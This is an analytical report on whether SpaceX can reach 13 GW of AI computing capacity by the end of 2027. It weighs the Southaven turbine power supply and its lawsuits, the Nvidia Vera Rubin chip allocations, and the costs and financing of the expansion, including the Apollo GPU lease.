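### What can 1,377 Megapacks do?

Knuhtsen and colleagues also report that 5.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of battery storage is "already being installed" at SpaceX's Colossus II, with more to come. That is 1,377 of Tesla's container-sized Megapack grid batteries, at about 4.3 megawatt-hours each. A July satellite image had shown 720, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*.

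The batteries mainly smooth out swings in the site's power demand. Thousands of processors training one model work in step, then pause together to exchange results, so demand can change sharply within seconds, faster than a gas turbine can easily follow. The batteries absorb surplus power when demand drops and release it when demand returns. If a turbine fails, they can also keep the machines running long enough to start another.

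Batteries also make a large customer easier for a utility to accept. LPM (2024), a Kentucky public broadcaster, reported that when TVA approved power for the first Colossus in 2024, xAI agreed to install Megapacks and reduce its demand within 30 minutes of a request. If Colossus II has a similar agreement, 5.9 GWh of batteries could replace 1 GW of grid power for almost six hours, which would cover many evening peaks.

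The same batteries could fill a 300 MW gap for about 20 hours:

5.9 GWh ÷ 0.3 GW = 19.7 hours

After that, the batteries would be empty. A constant 300 MW shortage uses 7.2 GWh a day, more than all the batteries hold. SpaceX can recharge them only when generation exceeds demand. If the shortage lasted for eight hot hours a day, the batteries would need to supply 2.4 GWh, and 150 MW of spare power over the other 16 hours would refill them, ignoring small losses. If the shortage lasted all day, there would be no spare power to recharge them, and adding Megapacks would only delay when they ran out.

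### How much electricity does 13 GW need?

At the same PUE of 1.10 to 1.15, 13 GW of nameplate compute needs 14.3 to 15 GW of facility power. SemiAnalysis counts more than 8 GW "under Elon's management." Supplying the remaining 6.3 to 7 GW would take five to six plants the size of the permanent one at Southaven.

SemiAnalysis presents a much smaller gap because it compares the 8 GW with the 9 GW of data center capacity it has identified. If that 9 GW is critical IT power, SemiAnalysis's usual measure, the sites would need about 10 GW of electricity, and SpaceX would be roughly 2 GW short of powering even those sites.

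Public sources account for about 6.5 GW of the 8 GW:

| Source | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent plant, Southaven | 1.24 GW | Has a permit; partly built |
| Mobile turbines staying at Southaven into 2027 | 1.2 GW | Must leave by July 14, 2027 |
| Heavy turbines from Doosan | 1.9 GW | On order |
| TVA connection, Colossus II | Almost 1 GW, by Musk's account | In use |
| Grid and gas, first Colossus | 0.5 GW | In use |
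| Turbine plant, Starbase | 0.7 GW | Has a permit; installation under way |

The total could be lower because SpaceX may move some of the Southaven trailers to Starbase. Knuhtsen and colleagues list "relocating mobile turbines" among the topics in the paid part of their article. Under a generous assumption about deliveries, the fuel cells SpaceX wants at Starbase could add a little over 1 GW of electricity by the end of 2027. Even then, the known supply would cover only about half of what 13 GW of computing requires.

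### Can SpaceX get enough turbines?

Cleanview, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the company agreed on April 30, 2026, to pay about $2 billion for mobile turbines and related equipment, and that earlier in the year it had signed purchase agreements worth $925 million through 2029. Solaris, which rents out turbines, has committed 1.14 GW to SpaceX, two-thirds of Solaris's order book. Much of that capacity may already be at Southaven. According to Pallone's letter, Musk also personally spent around $1 billion on a company that owns a large fleet of mobile turbines.

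Unlike most data center builders, SpaceX owns trailer-mounted turbines, which it can move to a new site once the old one has a permanent power supply. But moving turbines doesn't increase the total amount of power available. The 1.2 GW of turbines that have to leave Southaven in 2027 could start another campus, but Colossus II would need replacement power.

The Doosan order adds five turbines of 380 MW each. Each produces more than a dozen of the biggest trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven combined. Machines that size need foundations, a large gas supply and a full air permit. Gas supply alone can be a problem. In May, Cleanview noted that Colossus II had only a small gas line and no connection to a major pipeline.

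SemiAnalysis believes there is enough equipment. Its Energy Model tracks the generators available each quarter from more than 30 suppliers of turbines, engines and fuel cells, but only subscribers can see the list. The delays at Southaven are a reason for doubt, because SpaceX had money, land and a permit there and still couldn't get all 41 turbines built on schedule.

Musk's October plan to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027 would take about 16 plants of that size if SpaceX used only gas.

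### Could a court shut the Southaven turbines down?

In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and the subsidiary that runs the plant. It argues that the temporary turbines together form a large power plant, which needs a federal Clean Air Act permit before anyone builds or runs it. In its complaint, the NAACP describes at least 27 turbines and estimates that they could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the 250-ton limit that SpaceX is trying to stay below at Starbase.

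On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources," according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's July 2025 letter. Brown agreed that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court didn't have to follow that view.

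The ruling takes away xAI's main defense, but it doesn't decide whether the company broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already taken a similar position in January, when it wrote in a new rule that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources.

Mississippi's regulators disagree. In the July order, MDEQ and SpaceX's subsidiary declared that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements." MDEQ said it used its discretion to let the 13 turbines stay longer, partly because they had strong emission controls. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the agency wouldn't comment beyond the order when Mississippi Today asked why it had extended the deadline. Environmental groups said the deal would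 allow "illegal air pollution" for another year, according to the Memphis Flyer.

The US Justice Department also sided with SpaceX, asking the court in June to dismiss the suit. It argued that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security because the military uses Grok. The court refused on October 19. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, making a similar argument about the military.

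The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Fines alone probably wouldn't change SpaceX's plans. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines could reach about $3.4 million a day, while Anthropic's contract for computing at the two Memphis sites brings in about $41 million a day.

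An order to stop running the turbines would hurt far more, but its effect depends on the date. In January 2027 it could remove up to 1.2 GW of generation, enough for more than 1 GW of computing. Only 11 mobile turbines will be left by June, and none after July 14. The NAACP would need an order that covers later arrivals, because all 27 turbines on the site at the start of 2026 should be gone by December 31 of that year. The lawsuit therefore threatens SpaceX's capacity in the first half of 2027 much more than at the end of the year.

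A separate challenge to the permanent plant could do more lasting damage. MDEQ's permit board approved the plant's 41 turbines on March 11. More than 300 people had attended a public hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP, appealed in April. If it won after the temporary turbines had left, Colossus II could lose its only large onsite power supply. But the permanent plant is easier to defend than the temporary turbines because its permit sets strict emission limits, and a successful appeal might lead to new conditions instead of a shutdown.

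SpaceX hasn't commented publicly on Brown's ruling. In July it said it was "rapidly removing" the mobile turbines as the permanent plant came online, and Memphis Flyer quoted the company's promise to remove them all by July 2027.

### Noise lawsuits and home purchases

In June, Mississippi residents near the plant also filed a class action against xAI and SpaceX, claiming that "omnipresent and inescapable" noise had damaged their health and the value of their homes, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI, SpaceX hit with class action over data center ‘nuisance’* (2026). An acoustics firm estimated in March that low-frequency noise from the turbines could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance.

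SpaceX and xAI asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying they rest on "flawed legal theories," according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The company also says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines. When Scientific American's reporter visited, a $7 million wall was already standing, but nearby homes were still noisy.

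Memphis residents filed a second class action in Tennessee on September 23. It covers the data centers as well as the power plant, according to *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that brought the suit. So removing the trailers wouldn't end that dispute.

SpaceX is now trying to buy out its neighbors. Real estate agents have gone door to door in Southaven's Colonial Hills neighborhood with offers for hundreds of homes, on condition that the owners don't sue, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's SpaceXSI offers to buy hundreds of homes* (2026). Buying 500 homes at $300,000 each would cost $150 million, less than four days of Anthropic's payments. The purchases could reduce the number of plaintiffs, but owners who refuse can still sue.

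Noise claims usually end in compensation or quieter equipment, so they are less likely to stop the plant than problems with its air permits. But they may make other towns more reluctant to accept data centers. In August, Memphis's city council gave initial approval to a temporary pause on new data centers. At least 15 states have considered restrictions, though about half of those proposals failed.

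### Can SpaceX repeat this elsewhere?

SpaceX got Colossus II running quickly because it could install turbines first and get a permit later. It did much the same at the first Colossus, where opponents counted 35 turbines before the county approved a permit for 15. Brown's ruling makes that approach riskier, particularly in Mississippi, and opponents in other states can make a similar argument based on the EPA's January rule. SpaceX could still try it where regulators are friendly, since a lawsuit can take more than a year to decide.

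Getting a full permit first would use up most of the time left. Mississippi took about seven months to approve the permanent plant. At that pace, if SpaceX applied in December 2026, it would receive a permit in July 2027 and have less than six months to finish the plant and start the processors.

Getting a permit from Texas is faster. The state approved the Starbase turbines in ten weeks. But that permit covers only about 0.75 GW at a time, and SpaceX stayed just below the federal pollution threshold to qualify for the looser rules. To supply the missing 6.3 to 7 GW this way, it would need about nine such plants, far enough apart and independent enough that regulators didn't count their emissions together.

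## Can SpaceX get enough chips?

SpaceX will get enough of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to add about 4 GW in 2027, according to the best public estimate, well short of the 10 GW Musk plans to add. The estimate comes from one analyst, and neither company has confirmed it. If the estimate is right, SpaceX could end 2027 with roughly half of its 13 GW target, even if it finishes every building and power plant on time.

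### How fast are processors arriving now?

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's current pace of 200,000 to 220,000 GB300 processors a month adds 0.28 to 0.44 GW a month. Adding 10 GW in 2027 would take about 0.83 GW a month, two to three times the current pace. The multiple is probably close to two, because SpaceX's own figure of 2 kW per GB300 is at the top of the range Cape Fear Advisors assumed.

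Musk's September schedule implies a similar pace and would bring SpaceX's total to nearly 1.44 million processors by the end of the year (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

That pace is new, however. SpaceX's nameplate compute grew by only 0.3 GW in the third quarter, equivalent to about 50,000 GB300s a month. SpaceX has to sustain four times that rate to match Musk's description, and then double the higher rate for 2027.

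The increase looks smaller in processors than in gigawatts, because each Vera Rubin draws more power than a GB300. SpaceX would have to install 300,000 to 315,000 Vera Rubins a month, about one and a half times the number of GB300s it says it is installing now.

### How many Vera Rubin processors make 10 GW?

Nanos gave a range of 190 to 200 kW per rack, so reaching 10 GW takes 50,000 to 52,600 racks. At 72 processors per rack, that is 3.6 to 3.8 million processors.

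SpaceX's "all-in" power draw may include some equipment outside the racks, which would slightly reduce the number of racks it needs. Its figure of 2 kW per GB300 comes to 144 kW for a rack of 72 processors, about 7% more than the rack's 135 kW rating. If the all-in draw for Vera Rubin also exceeds the rack rating by about 7%, SpaceX would need about 47,000 to 49,000 racks.

The Decoder published a much lower count in August, writing that the expansion could take more than two million Rubin processors. It used Musk's earlier target of nearly 10 GW in total, which meant adding up to 8.6 GW, and didn't state how much power it assumed for each processor. Two million processors would have to draw 4.3 kW each to use 8.6 GW. At Nanos's figures, the same expansion needs 3.1 to 3.3 million processors, so The Decoder's count is correct only as a minimum.

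### What has Nvidia confirmed?

Three claims suggest that SpaceX has a large supply of Nvidia chips lined up, but none of them comes from Nvidia:

| Claim | Who made it | Has Nvidia confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX will build only on Nvidia | Musk, August | No public confirmation |
| SpaceX will get a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's 2027 GPUs | Musk, August | No public confirmation |
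| An order for 5 to 10 GW of new capacity in 2027 | SemiAnalysis, June | No public confirmation |

Musk called the share of Nvidia's output "our understanding with NVIDIA," according to SpaceX's transcript. An understanding may be less than a signed contract, and he gave no number. The order is even vaguer, because Knuhtsen and colleagues don't name the supplier in the free part of their article.

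Nvidia's announcements are narrower. In August, the company said that a version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack adapted for space would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and that the partners would expand the project in 2028, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026). SpaceX also plans to use Nvidia's Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside the GPUs, according to Hsiao's *SpaceXAI to use Nvidia Vera CPUs for faster agentic AI at scale* (2026), published the same day. These announcements show a close partnership, but not how many racks SpaceX will get for its data centers on the ground.

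SpaceX's financing is better evidence that it is buying chips. *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company closed a $44 billion financing deal for Vera Rubin processors in November. In October, *SpaceX reportedly seeking $40 billion debt package for Nvidia AI hardware* (Shilov, 2026) estimated that $40 billion would buy about 5,000 racks, or about $8 million per rack. At that price, $44 billion would buy about 5,500 racks, enough for about 1.1 GW.

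SpaceX relies on Nvidia alone for its chips, so it has no obvious alternative if Nvidia delivers fewer than SpaceX wants. SpaceX had evaluated Google's TPUs and AMD's processors, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think it dropped them because of the prospect of financing from Nvidia. If SpaceX changed its mind, it would join other customers already waiting for those chips.

### How much of Nvidia's 2027 output would SpaceX need?

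Jeff Pu, an analyst at the brokerage GF Securities, published the most specific estimate on October 27, a week after Musk raised his target. According to his note, as summarized in *SpaceX leva 20 mil racks da Nvidia Vera Rubin* (Rockweew, 2026), SpaceX asked Nvidia for 30,000 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks for 2027 and Nvidia allocated it 20,000. Pu expects Nvidia's customers to receive 96,000 of these racks in total, with SpaceX getting 21%, more than any other buyer.

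| 2027 supply | Racks | Processors | Compute | SpaceX total at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu's estimate of SpaceX's allocation | 20,000 | 1.4 million | 3.8–4.0 GW | 6.3–7.0 GW |
| Pu's estimate of SpaceX's request | 30,000 | 2.2 million | 5.7–6.0 GW | 8.2–9.0 GW |
| Needed to add 10 GW | 50,000–52,600 | 3.6–3.8 million | 10 GW | 12.5–13 GW |
| Pu's forecast for all customers | 96,000 | 6.9 million | 18.2–19.2 GW | |

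The last column adds each supply to the 2.5 to 3 GW that Musk expects at the end of 2026.

An allocation of 20,000 racks would be consistent with Musk's remark about a "very significant percent," but it wouldn't speed up SpaceX's growth. Spread over the year, it would supply 120,000 processors a month, or about 0.33 GW. SpaceX's current GB300 deliveries already add 0.40 to 0.44 GW a month, at 2 kW per processor.

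Even 30,000 racks would leave SpaceX at 8 to 9 GW, which fits Musk's August forecast much better than his October one and is within the 5 to 10 GW range that SemiAnalysis reported in June. SpaceX may have requested the racks before Musk raised the target, or it may be planning to get the rest of its processors another way.

The obvious way to get more chips is to keep buying GB300s. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) described the commitment as exclusive to the Vera Rubin architecture, but in the transcript Musk said "exclusively on NVIDIA," which would allow older Nvidia systems. If SpaceX received 200,000 to 220,000 GB300s a month throughout 2027, they would add 4.8 to 5.3 GW. Together with Pu's allocation, SpaceX would have 8.6 to 9.3 GW of new compute and a total of about 11 to 12 GW.

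That would be close to the target, but Nvidia would have to keep making large numbers of the older processors for one customer while increasing production of the new ones, which need some of the same factory capacity. No public source describes GB300 orders on that scale for 2027.

Pu's figures also deserve some caution, because analysts who cover Nvidia's suppliers often estimate allocations from conversations with assemblers, and Nvidia can change an allocation during the year. If other customers' buildings are late, Nvidia could send their racks to SpaceX, which may have powered halls waiting. But to add 10 GW with Vera Rubin alone, SpaceX would need at least 30,000 extra racks, about 40% of what Pu expects all other customers to receive.

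### Can Nvidia make more?

Nvidia has only begun to ship Vera Rubin in volume. It took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of the quarter's revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At $8 million a rack, that is about 2,500 racks. The real number may be higher, since part of a rack's price goes to the companies that assemble it.

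To add 10 GW in 2027, SpaceX would need about 13,000 racks a quarter, roughly five times as many as all of Nvidia's customers received in that first quarter. Pu's forecast for the whole market averages 24,000 a quarter, nearly ten times the first-quarter total, so it already assumes a very steep increase. Even if Nvidia meets that forecast, the timing could hurt SpaceX, because output will probably be highest late in the year and a rack that leaves the factory in mid-December has little chance of being installed by the 31st.

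Two manufacturing steps make the increase hard to speed up. One is advanced packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A finished processor can't be used for AI until this is done. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, does most of this work, and it has to install specialized equipment before it can package more processors.

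The other is the memory itself. Vera Rubin uses HBM4, a type of high-bandwidth memory made by stacking memory chips. Musk told investors in August that memory was the limiting factor for AI, with output growing about 20% a year and demand about 200%. His 20% covers the whole memory industry, so HBM4 output could grow faster if manufacturers switch production to it from ordinary memory. But they have to convert and test production lines first, and Nvidia's other customers want the same chips.

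Rockweew reported that HBM4 was still in tight supply in October. Nvidia had lowered Vera Rubin's specifications in September, cutting the NVL72's memory bandwidth by up to 26%. The lower specifications may let Nvidia accept more of the memory its suppliers produce, but they would also slow some AI work. That slowdown wouldn't change SpaceX's gigawatt figure, because nameplate compute measures power draw, not speed.

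Nvidia has been preparing for much higher output. Shilov reported that its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. It forecasts nearly $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). These figures make a large increase in output in 2027 credible, but they don't show that SpaceX will get half of that increase.

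### What would SpaceX's orders mean for other buyers?

Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX's chip purchases in 2027 would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's annualized revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16%.

The range matches a simple calculation. The latest quarterly revenue Nvidia had reported at the time was $96.2 billion, or about $385 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors put the minimum cost of SpaceX's 2027 expansion at $225 billion:

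All of it spent with Nvidia: $225 billion ÷ $385 billion = 58%

Half of it spent with Nvidia: $112.5 billion ÷ $385 billion = 29%

If that is the method, the top of the range is too high, because the $225 billion budget also has to cover buildings, cooling and power. Nvidia has also grown since then. Its forecast for the current quarter, about $520 billion at an annual rate, lowers the range to 22% to 43%.

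On the other hand, $225 billion may be much too low. At $8 million each, 50,000 racks would cost $400 billion, excluding buildings. Comparing the number of racks doesn't require a price estimate and uses the same year for both figures. By that measure, 10 GW of Vera Rubin would take 52% to 55% of the racks Pu forecasts for 2027, near the top of Cape Fear Advisors' original range.

The 16% is not quite comparable either. Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that buy its chips and build servers for several cloud companies, so the largest customer may not be a cloud company. SpaceX's purchases could also appear under a manufacturer's name, since Pu expects Foxconn to assemble 45% of its data center orders. Still, it would be very unusual for a single end user to take more than half of Nvidia's newest systems.

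Everyone else would have to share 43,000 to 46,000 racks (8 to 9 GW), instead of the 76,000 racks that Pu's estimate leaves them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI alone has announced plans for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, although not all for 2027. Anthropic is less exposed because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips.

Nvidia has good reasons to avoid such an outcome. Customers that couldn't get its processors would buy from AMD or put more money into their own chips, and some might not come back. Nvidia would also depend heavily on one buyer's ability to pay and to finish its buildings. But it has an interest in rewarding a customer that uses no other supplier and installs racks quickly, which could explain why SpaceX's allocation is already the largest.

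### Why can't TeraFab's chips help in 2027?

Musk's own chip factory will come too late. Cape Fear Advisors takes his October remarks to mean volume production around the third quarter of 2028, six to nine months after the deadline for 13 GW.

SpaceX confirmed the project only in August 2026. A new chip factory needs extremely clean production halls and hundreds of precision machines, which engineers then have to adjust until enough of the chips work. After that, an advanced chip takes about three months to make, and SpaceX would have to package it, add memory and build it into a tested system. The project would miss the end of 2027 even if it ran six months ahead of schedule. Any early chips might not count toward the target either, because SpaceX intends them mainly for robots, cars and satellites.

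Musk also wants to use a simplified version of the NVL72 on the ground, based on the computer for SpaceX's Starmind satellites. He expects it to cost less and work better than the standard rack. But it uses the same Vera Rubin processors, so SpaceX would still have to get them from Nvidia. Any processors it launches into orbit in late 2027 will also leave fewer for its data centers on Earth.

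## How would SpaceX pay for it?

SpaceX would have to borrow heavily or sell new shares to add 10 GW in 2027. Published estimates of the cost range from $225 billion to $500 billion, and the price of Nvidia's new racks points toward the upper end. SpaceX's cash, likely earnings and signed financing total roughly $145 billion to $170 billion. Rent from new data centers could cover part of the difference, but SpaceX has to pay for chips and buildings before customers pay to use them.

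### What does a gigawatt cost?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost at $50 billion per GW but gave no breakdown in the free part of their article. At that price, they expected SpaceX to spend $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, about as much as they expected Amazon's cloud business or Google to spend. They called it "an unbelievable number" for a company that earns far less than those two.

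Cape Fear Advisors worked from SpaceX's own figures and got $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion. For the low figure, it took the bottom of SpaceX's spending forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, $35 billion, and assumed that the AI segment would get the same share as in the third quarter, about 84%. It then divided by the most compute SpaceX might add in the quarter:

$35 billion × 84% ÷ 1.3 GW = about $22.5 billion per GW

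The high figure is everything SpaceX and xAI had spent on AI equipment and buildings by the end of September, divided by the capacity installed:

$58.8 billion ÷ 1.7 GW = about $34.5 billion per GW

The low figure leaves out some equipment. In the first half of 2026, SpaceX received $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and similar deals that don't appear in its capital expenditure. It also owed suppliers $5 billion more at the end of the third quarter than at the start. The high figure includes too much, because it counts money spent on data centers that SpaceX hadn't finished.

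This timing problem affects any estimate that divides spending by capacity. SpaceX spent about $16.5 billion on AI in the third quarter, based on Cape Fear Advisors' total minus the earlier quarters listed by Bavto (2026). It added only 0.3 GW that quarter, which works out to $55 billion per GW. Much of that money probably went toward capacity that will open later.

Other companies' costs fall between the two estimates. Cape Fear Advisors calculated $28 billion per GW for equipment alone at the neocloud Nscale, and about $37 billion per GW for Nscale's Monarch project with everything included. In a note, Goldman Sachs put CoreWeave's cost at $30 billion per GW. SpaceX may build for less because it works quickly and supplies much of its own power.

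The biggest difference, though, is probably the chips. Cape Fear Advisors' figures reflect what SpaceX paid for GB300s and older processors, while most of the 2027 expansion would use Vera Rubin. At about $8 million each, Vera Rubin racks alone would cost $40 billion to $42 billion per GW, already above Cape Fear Advisors' high figure. Buildings, cooling and power would add $8 billion to $10 billion, bringing the total to about SemiAnalysis's $50 billion. The rack price is an estimate, and a customer as large as SpaceX might get a discount, but $50 billion looks closer than $22.5 billion to the cost of a Vera Rubin gigawatt.

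### What would 10 GW cost in 2027?

| Estimate | Cost per GW | Capacity added | 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, low | $22.5 billion | 10 GW | $225 billion |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high | $34.5 billion | 10.5 GW | $362 billion |
| Vera Rubin racks alone, at $8 million each | $40–42 billion | 10 GW | $400–421 billion |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | $50 billion | 10 GW | $500 billion |

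Even the lowest bill would be more than two and a half times SpaceX's expected capital expenditure for 2026, including rockets and satellites. It spent $10.1 billion in the first quarter, $18.4 billion in the second and $19.6 billion in the third. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen expects another $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, which would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion. In August SpaceX had forecast quarterly spending "very similar" to the second quarter's.

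Before the October call, Wall Street analysts forecast that SpaceX's capital expenditure would be $197.4 billion in 2028, according to Gerut. Under the 13 GW plan, SpaceX would exceed that figure in 2027.

SpaceX may pay some of the 2027 bill in other years. It is already paying for sites that will open in 2027, and late that year it would start paying for 2028. The spare power and cooling that Musk wants would raise the cost above these estimates.

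A shortage of chips would lower the bill. If SpaceX got only enough Vera Rubin racks for 4 GW, it would need $90 billion to $200 billion.

### How much money does SpaceX have?

SpaceX had $89.9 billion in cash and marketable securities on September 30, down from the $100 billion it reported for June 30. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its latest quarterly filing, shows $51.3 billion in cash. The other $38.6 billion was in short-term securities, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). Cash alone had fallen from $93.5 billion in June, mostly because SpaceX moved money into securities.

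SpaceX also had $38 billion of debt at the end of September and could draw on a $5 billion credit line. It told investors that its liquidity and "other financing activities" would cover its needs for at least 12 months. This is weak evidence that it can afford 13 GW, because SpaceX was assuming it would raise more money.

SpaceX's operating profit was $2.8 billion in the third quarter, but that understates its incoming cash because it deducts depreciation on equipment the company has already bought. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, interest, taxes and some other costs, of $8.8 billion. At that rate, SpaceX would have about $35 billion a year to invest before paying interest and taxes.

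That amount should grow. Johnsen predicted in August that annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, The Information reported. If SpaceX reaches that level and keeps its third-quarter margin of about 60%, it would have about $60 billion a year.

SpaceX needs some of this money for other projects, including the TeraFab factory, Starship and new satellites. It has also agreed to buy radio spectrum for a reported $8 billion. By late August, Cape Fear Advisors had counted $430 billion of planned spending across the whole company.

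### What has SpaceX arranged since October?

SpaceX has signed one large financing deal since Musk raised the target. Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, manages an entity that will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment and lease them to SpaceX. The full amount would buy enough Vera Rubin racks for 1.2 to 1.3 GW. SpaceX would need about eight such deals to cover the processors for 10 GW.

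SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter on October 24. Musk declared the financing "closed" the next day, but the final lease did not follow until December 1. The principal was about $40 billion when the letter was signed, according to The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). Miller reported in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (2026) that SpaceX called it the largest committed GPU financing ever.

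Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, gives the final terms. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it, or $7.7 billion if the lessor buys everything. The lessor finances the remaining $43.6 billion. Each quarter, SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of that amount, plus interest at an average rate of about 8.28%. With all the equipment delivered, the first quarterly payment would be:

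Principal: $43.6 billion ÷ 19 = $2.3 billion

Interest: $43.6 billion × 8.28% ÷ 4 = $0.9 billion

Total: $3.2 billion

The payments would shrink as SpaceX paid down the principal. In the first full year they would total about $12.5 billion, or roughly $10 billion per GW. At SemiAnalysis's conservative rental price, SpaceX would take in about $12 billion a year per GW, leaving very little after the payments for power, buildings and staff. SpaceX therefore needs the much higher prices it now charges for fast delivery.

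Delays in getting data centers ready would be expensive. Each lease runs for about five years from the day the equipment arrives, and the October terms required SpaceX to pay rent quarterly in advance, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). If the first chips arrive in the first half of 2027 as planned and a data hall has no power, SpaceX will be paying for idle chips. The December filing doesn't name the data centers that will receive the equipment.

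Investors wanted a high return. In October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported expected rates of about 7.75% on the chip-backed part of the debt and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part, and described these rates as sharply higher than SpaceX had paid bondholders before. The final average rate was 8.28%, close to the rate expected on the lowest-rated part.

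The deal may make SpaceX look less indebted than it is, since SpaceX owes the rent however the lease is recorded. Bloomberg reported that the structure would keep the related liabilities off SpaceX's balance sheet, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026). But US accounting rules generally require companies to record a liability for any lease longer than a year, and secwatch.observer calls this one a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a loan.

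SpaceX has used similar arrangements before, selling AI equipment and renting it back in three deals linked to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. SpaceX records these deals as borrowing because they don't qualify as true sales, and it reported $12.9 billion for them under debt and finance leases. That amount and $25 billion of bonds appear to make up nearly all of its $38 billion debt.

### How large is the gap?

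SpaceX should have roughly $60 billion left at the end of 2026 if it spends what Johnsen forecast and earns about as much cash as in the third quarter. It could then draw on the following for 2027:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities left at the end of 2026 | About $60 billion |
| Cash from existing businesses in 2027 | $35–60 billion |
| Apollo lease | $43.6 billion |
| Credit line | $5 billion |
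| Total | About $145–170 billion |

That is generous, because it leaves SpaceX with no reserve and nothing for interest, taxes or rockets. The gap would be $55 billion to $80 billion on Cape Fear Advisors' low estimate and $190 billion to $215 billion on its high one. At $50 billion per GW, the gap would be $330 billion to $355 billion.

If chip supply limited SpaceX to 4 GW, as the best public estimate implies, the funding gap would be at most $55 billion even at SemiAnalysis's price. SpaceX could probably raise that, so money is a much greater obstacle to 13 GW than to 4 GW.

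### Could Nvidia, lenders or shareholders fill it?

SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help SpaceX pay through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customer money or lets it pay later. It infers this from Musk's commitment to Nvidia and cites no contract or filing. Musk, however, said he made the commitment because Nvidia's Vera Rubin has the best architecture.

Published accounts of the Apollo deal name Apollo, Goldman Sachs and the bond investor Pimco as actual or possible participants, but they don't name Nvidia as a lender. Nvidia could still be giving SpaceX easier payment terms. The $5 billion rise in what SpaceX owes suppliers shows that some of them are waiting to be paid, but not which ones. Even a generous delay of a few months would only postpone the bill, unless SpaceX received rent in the meantime.

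SpaceX could also sell more bonds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* that investors placed $89 billion of orders in June for the company's first investment-grade bonds, when it wanted to raise up to $25 billion. SpaceX planned to use the money to refinance a bridge loan, so the sale mostly replaced existing debt. Tunguz (2026) found that by August the bonds were trading below face value, and those due in 2056 had fallen by about 10%.

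Johnsen said in October that SpaceX was discussing "a number of available pools of debt capital" and was confident of keeping its investment-grade rating. Gerut reported that analysts already expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. If SpaceX borrowed enough to cover the whole funding gap under SemiAnalysis's cost estimate, its debt would pass $350 billion in 2027. At 8.28% interest, the new debt alone would cost $27 billion to $29 billion a year.

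New shares wouldn't require interest or repayment. SpaceX has about 13.6 billion shares, and Gerut's figures imply a price of about $146 on October 20, which values the company at nearly $2 trillion. At that price, SpaceX could raise $100 billion by issuing about 5% more shares. A sale that large would probably push the price down, and the stock has been volatile. In August it traded at about $125, below its $135 listing price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*.

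Still, a share sale may be the most realistic way to raise this much money quickly. Meta was planning to raise up to $95 billion in equity for its AI expansion, The Express Tribune reported in October. SpaceX has also used stock to pay for acquisitions, including Cursor. A merger with Tesla, which Musk called a "good idea" in October, could give SpaceX another source of money, but the two boards have only set up a committee to study it.

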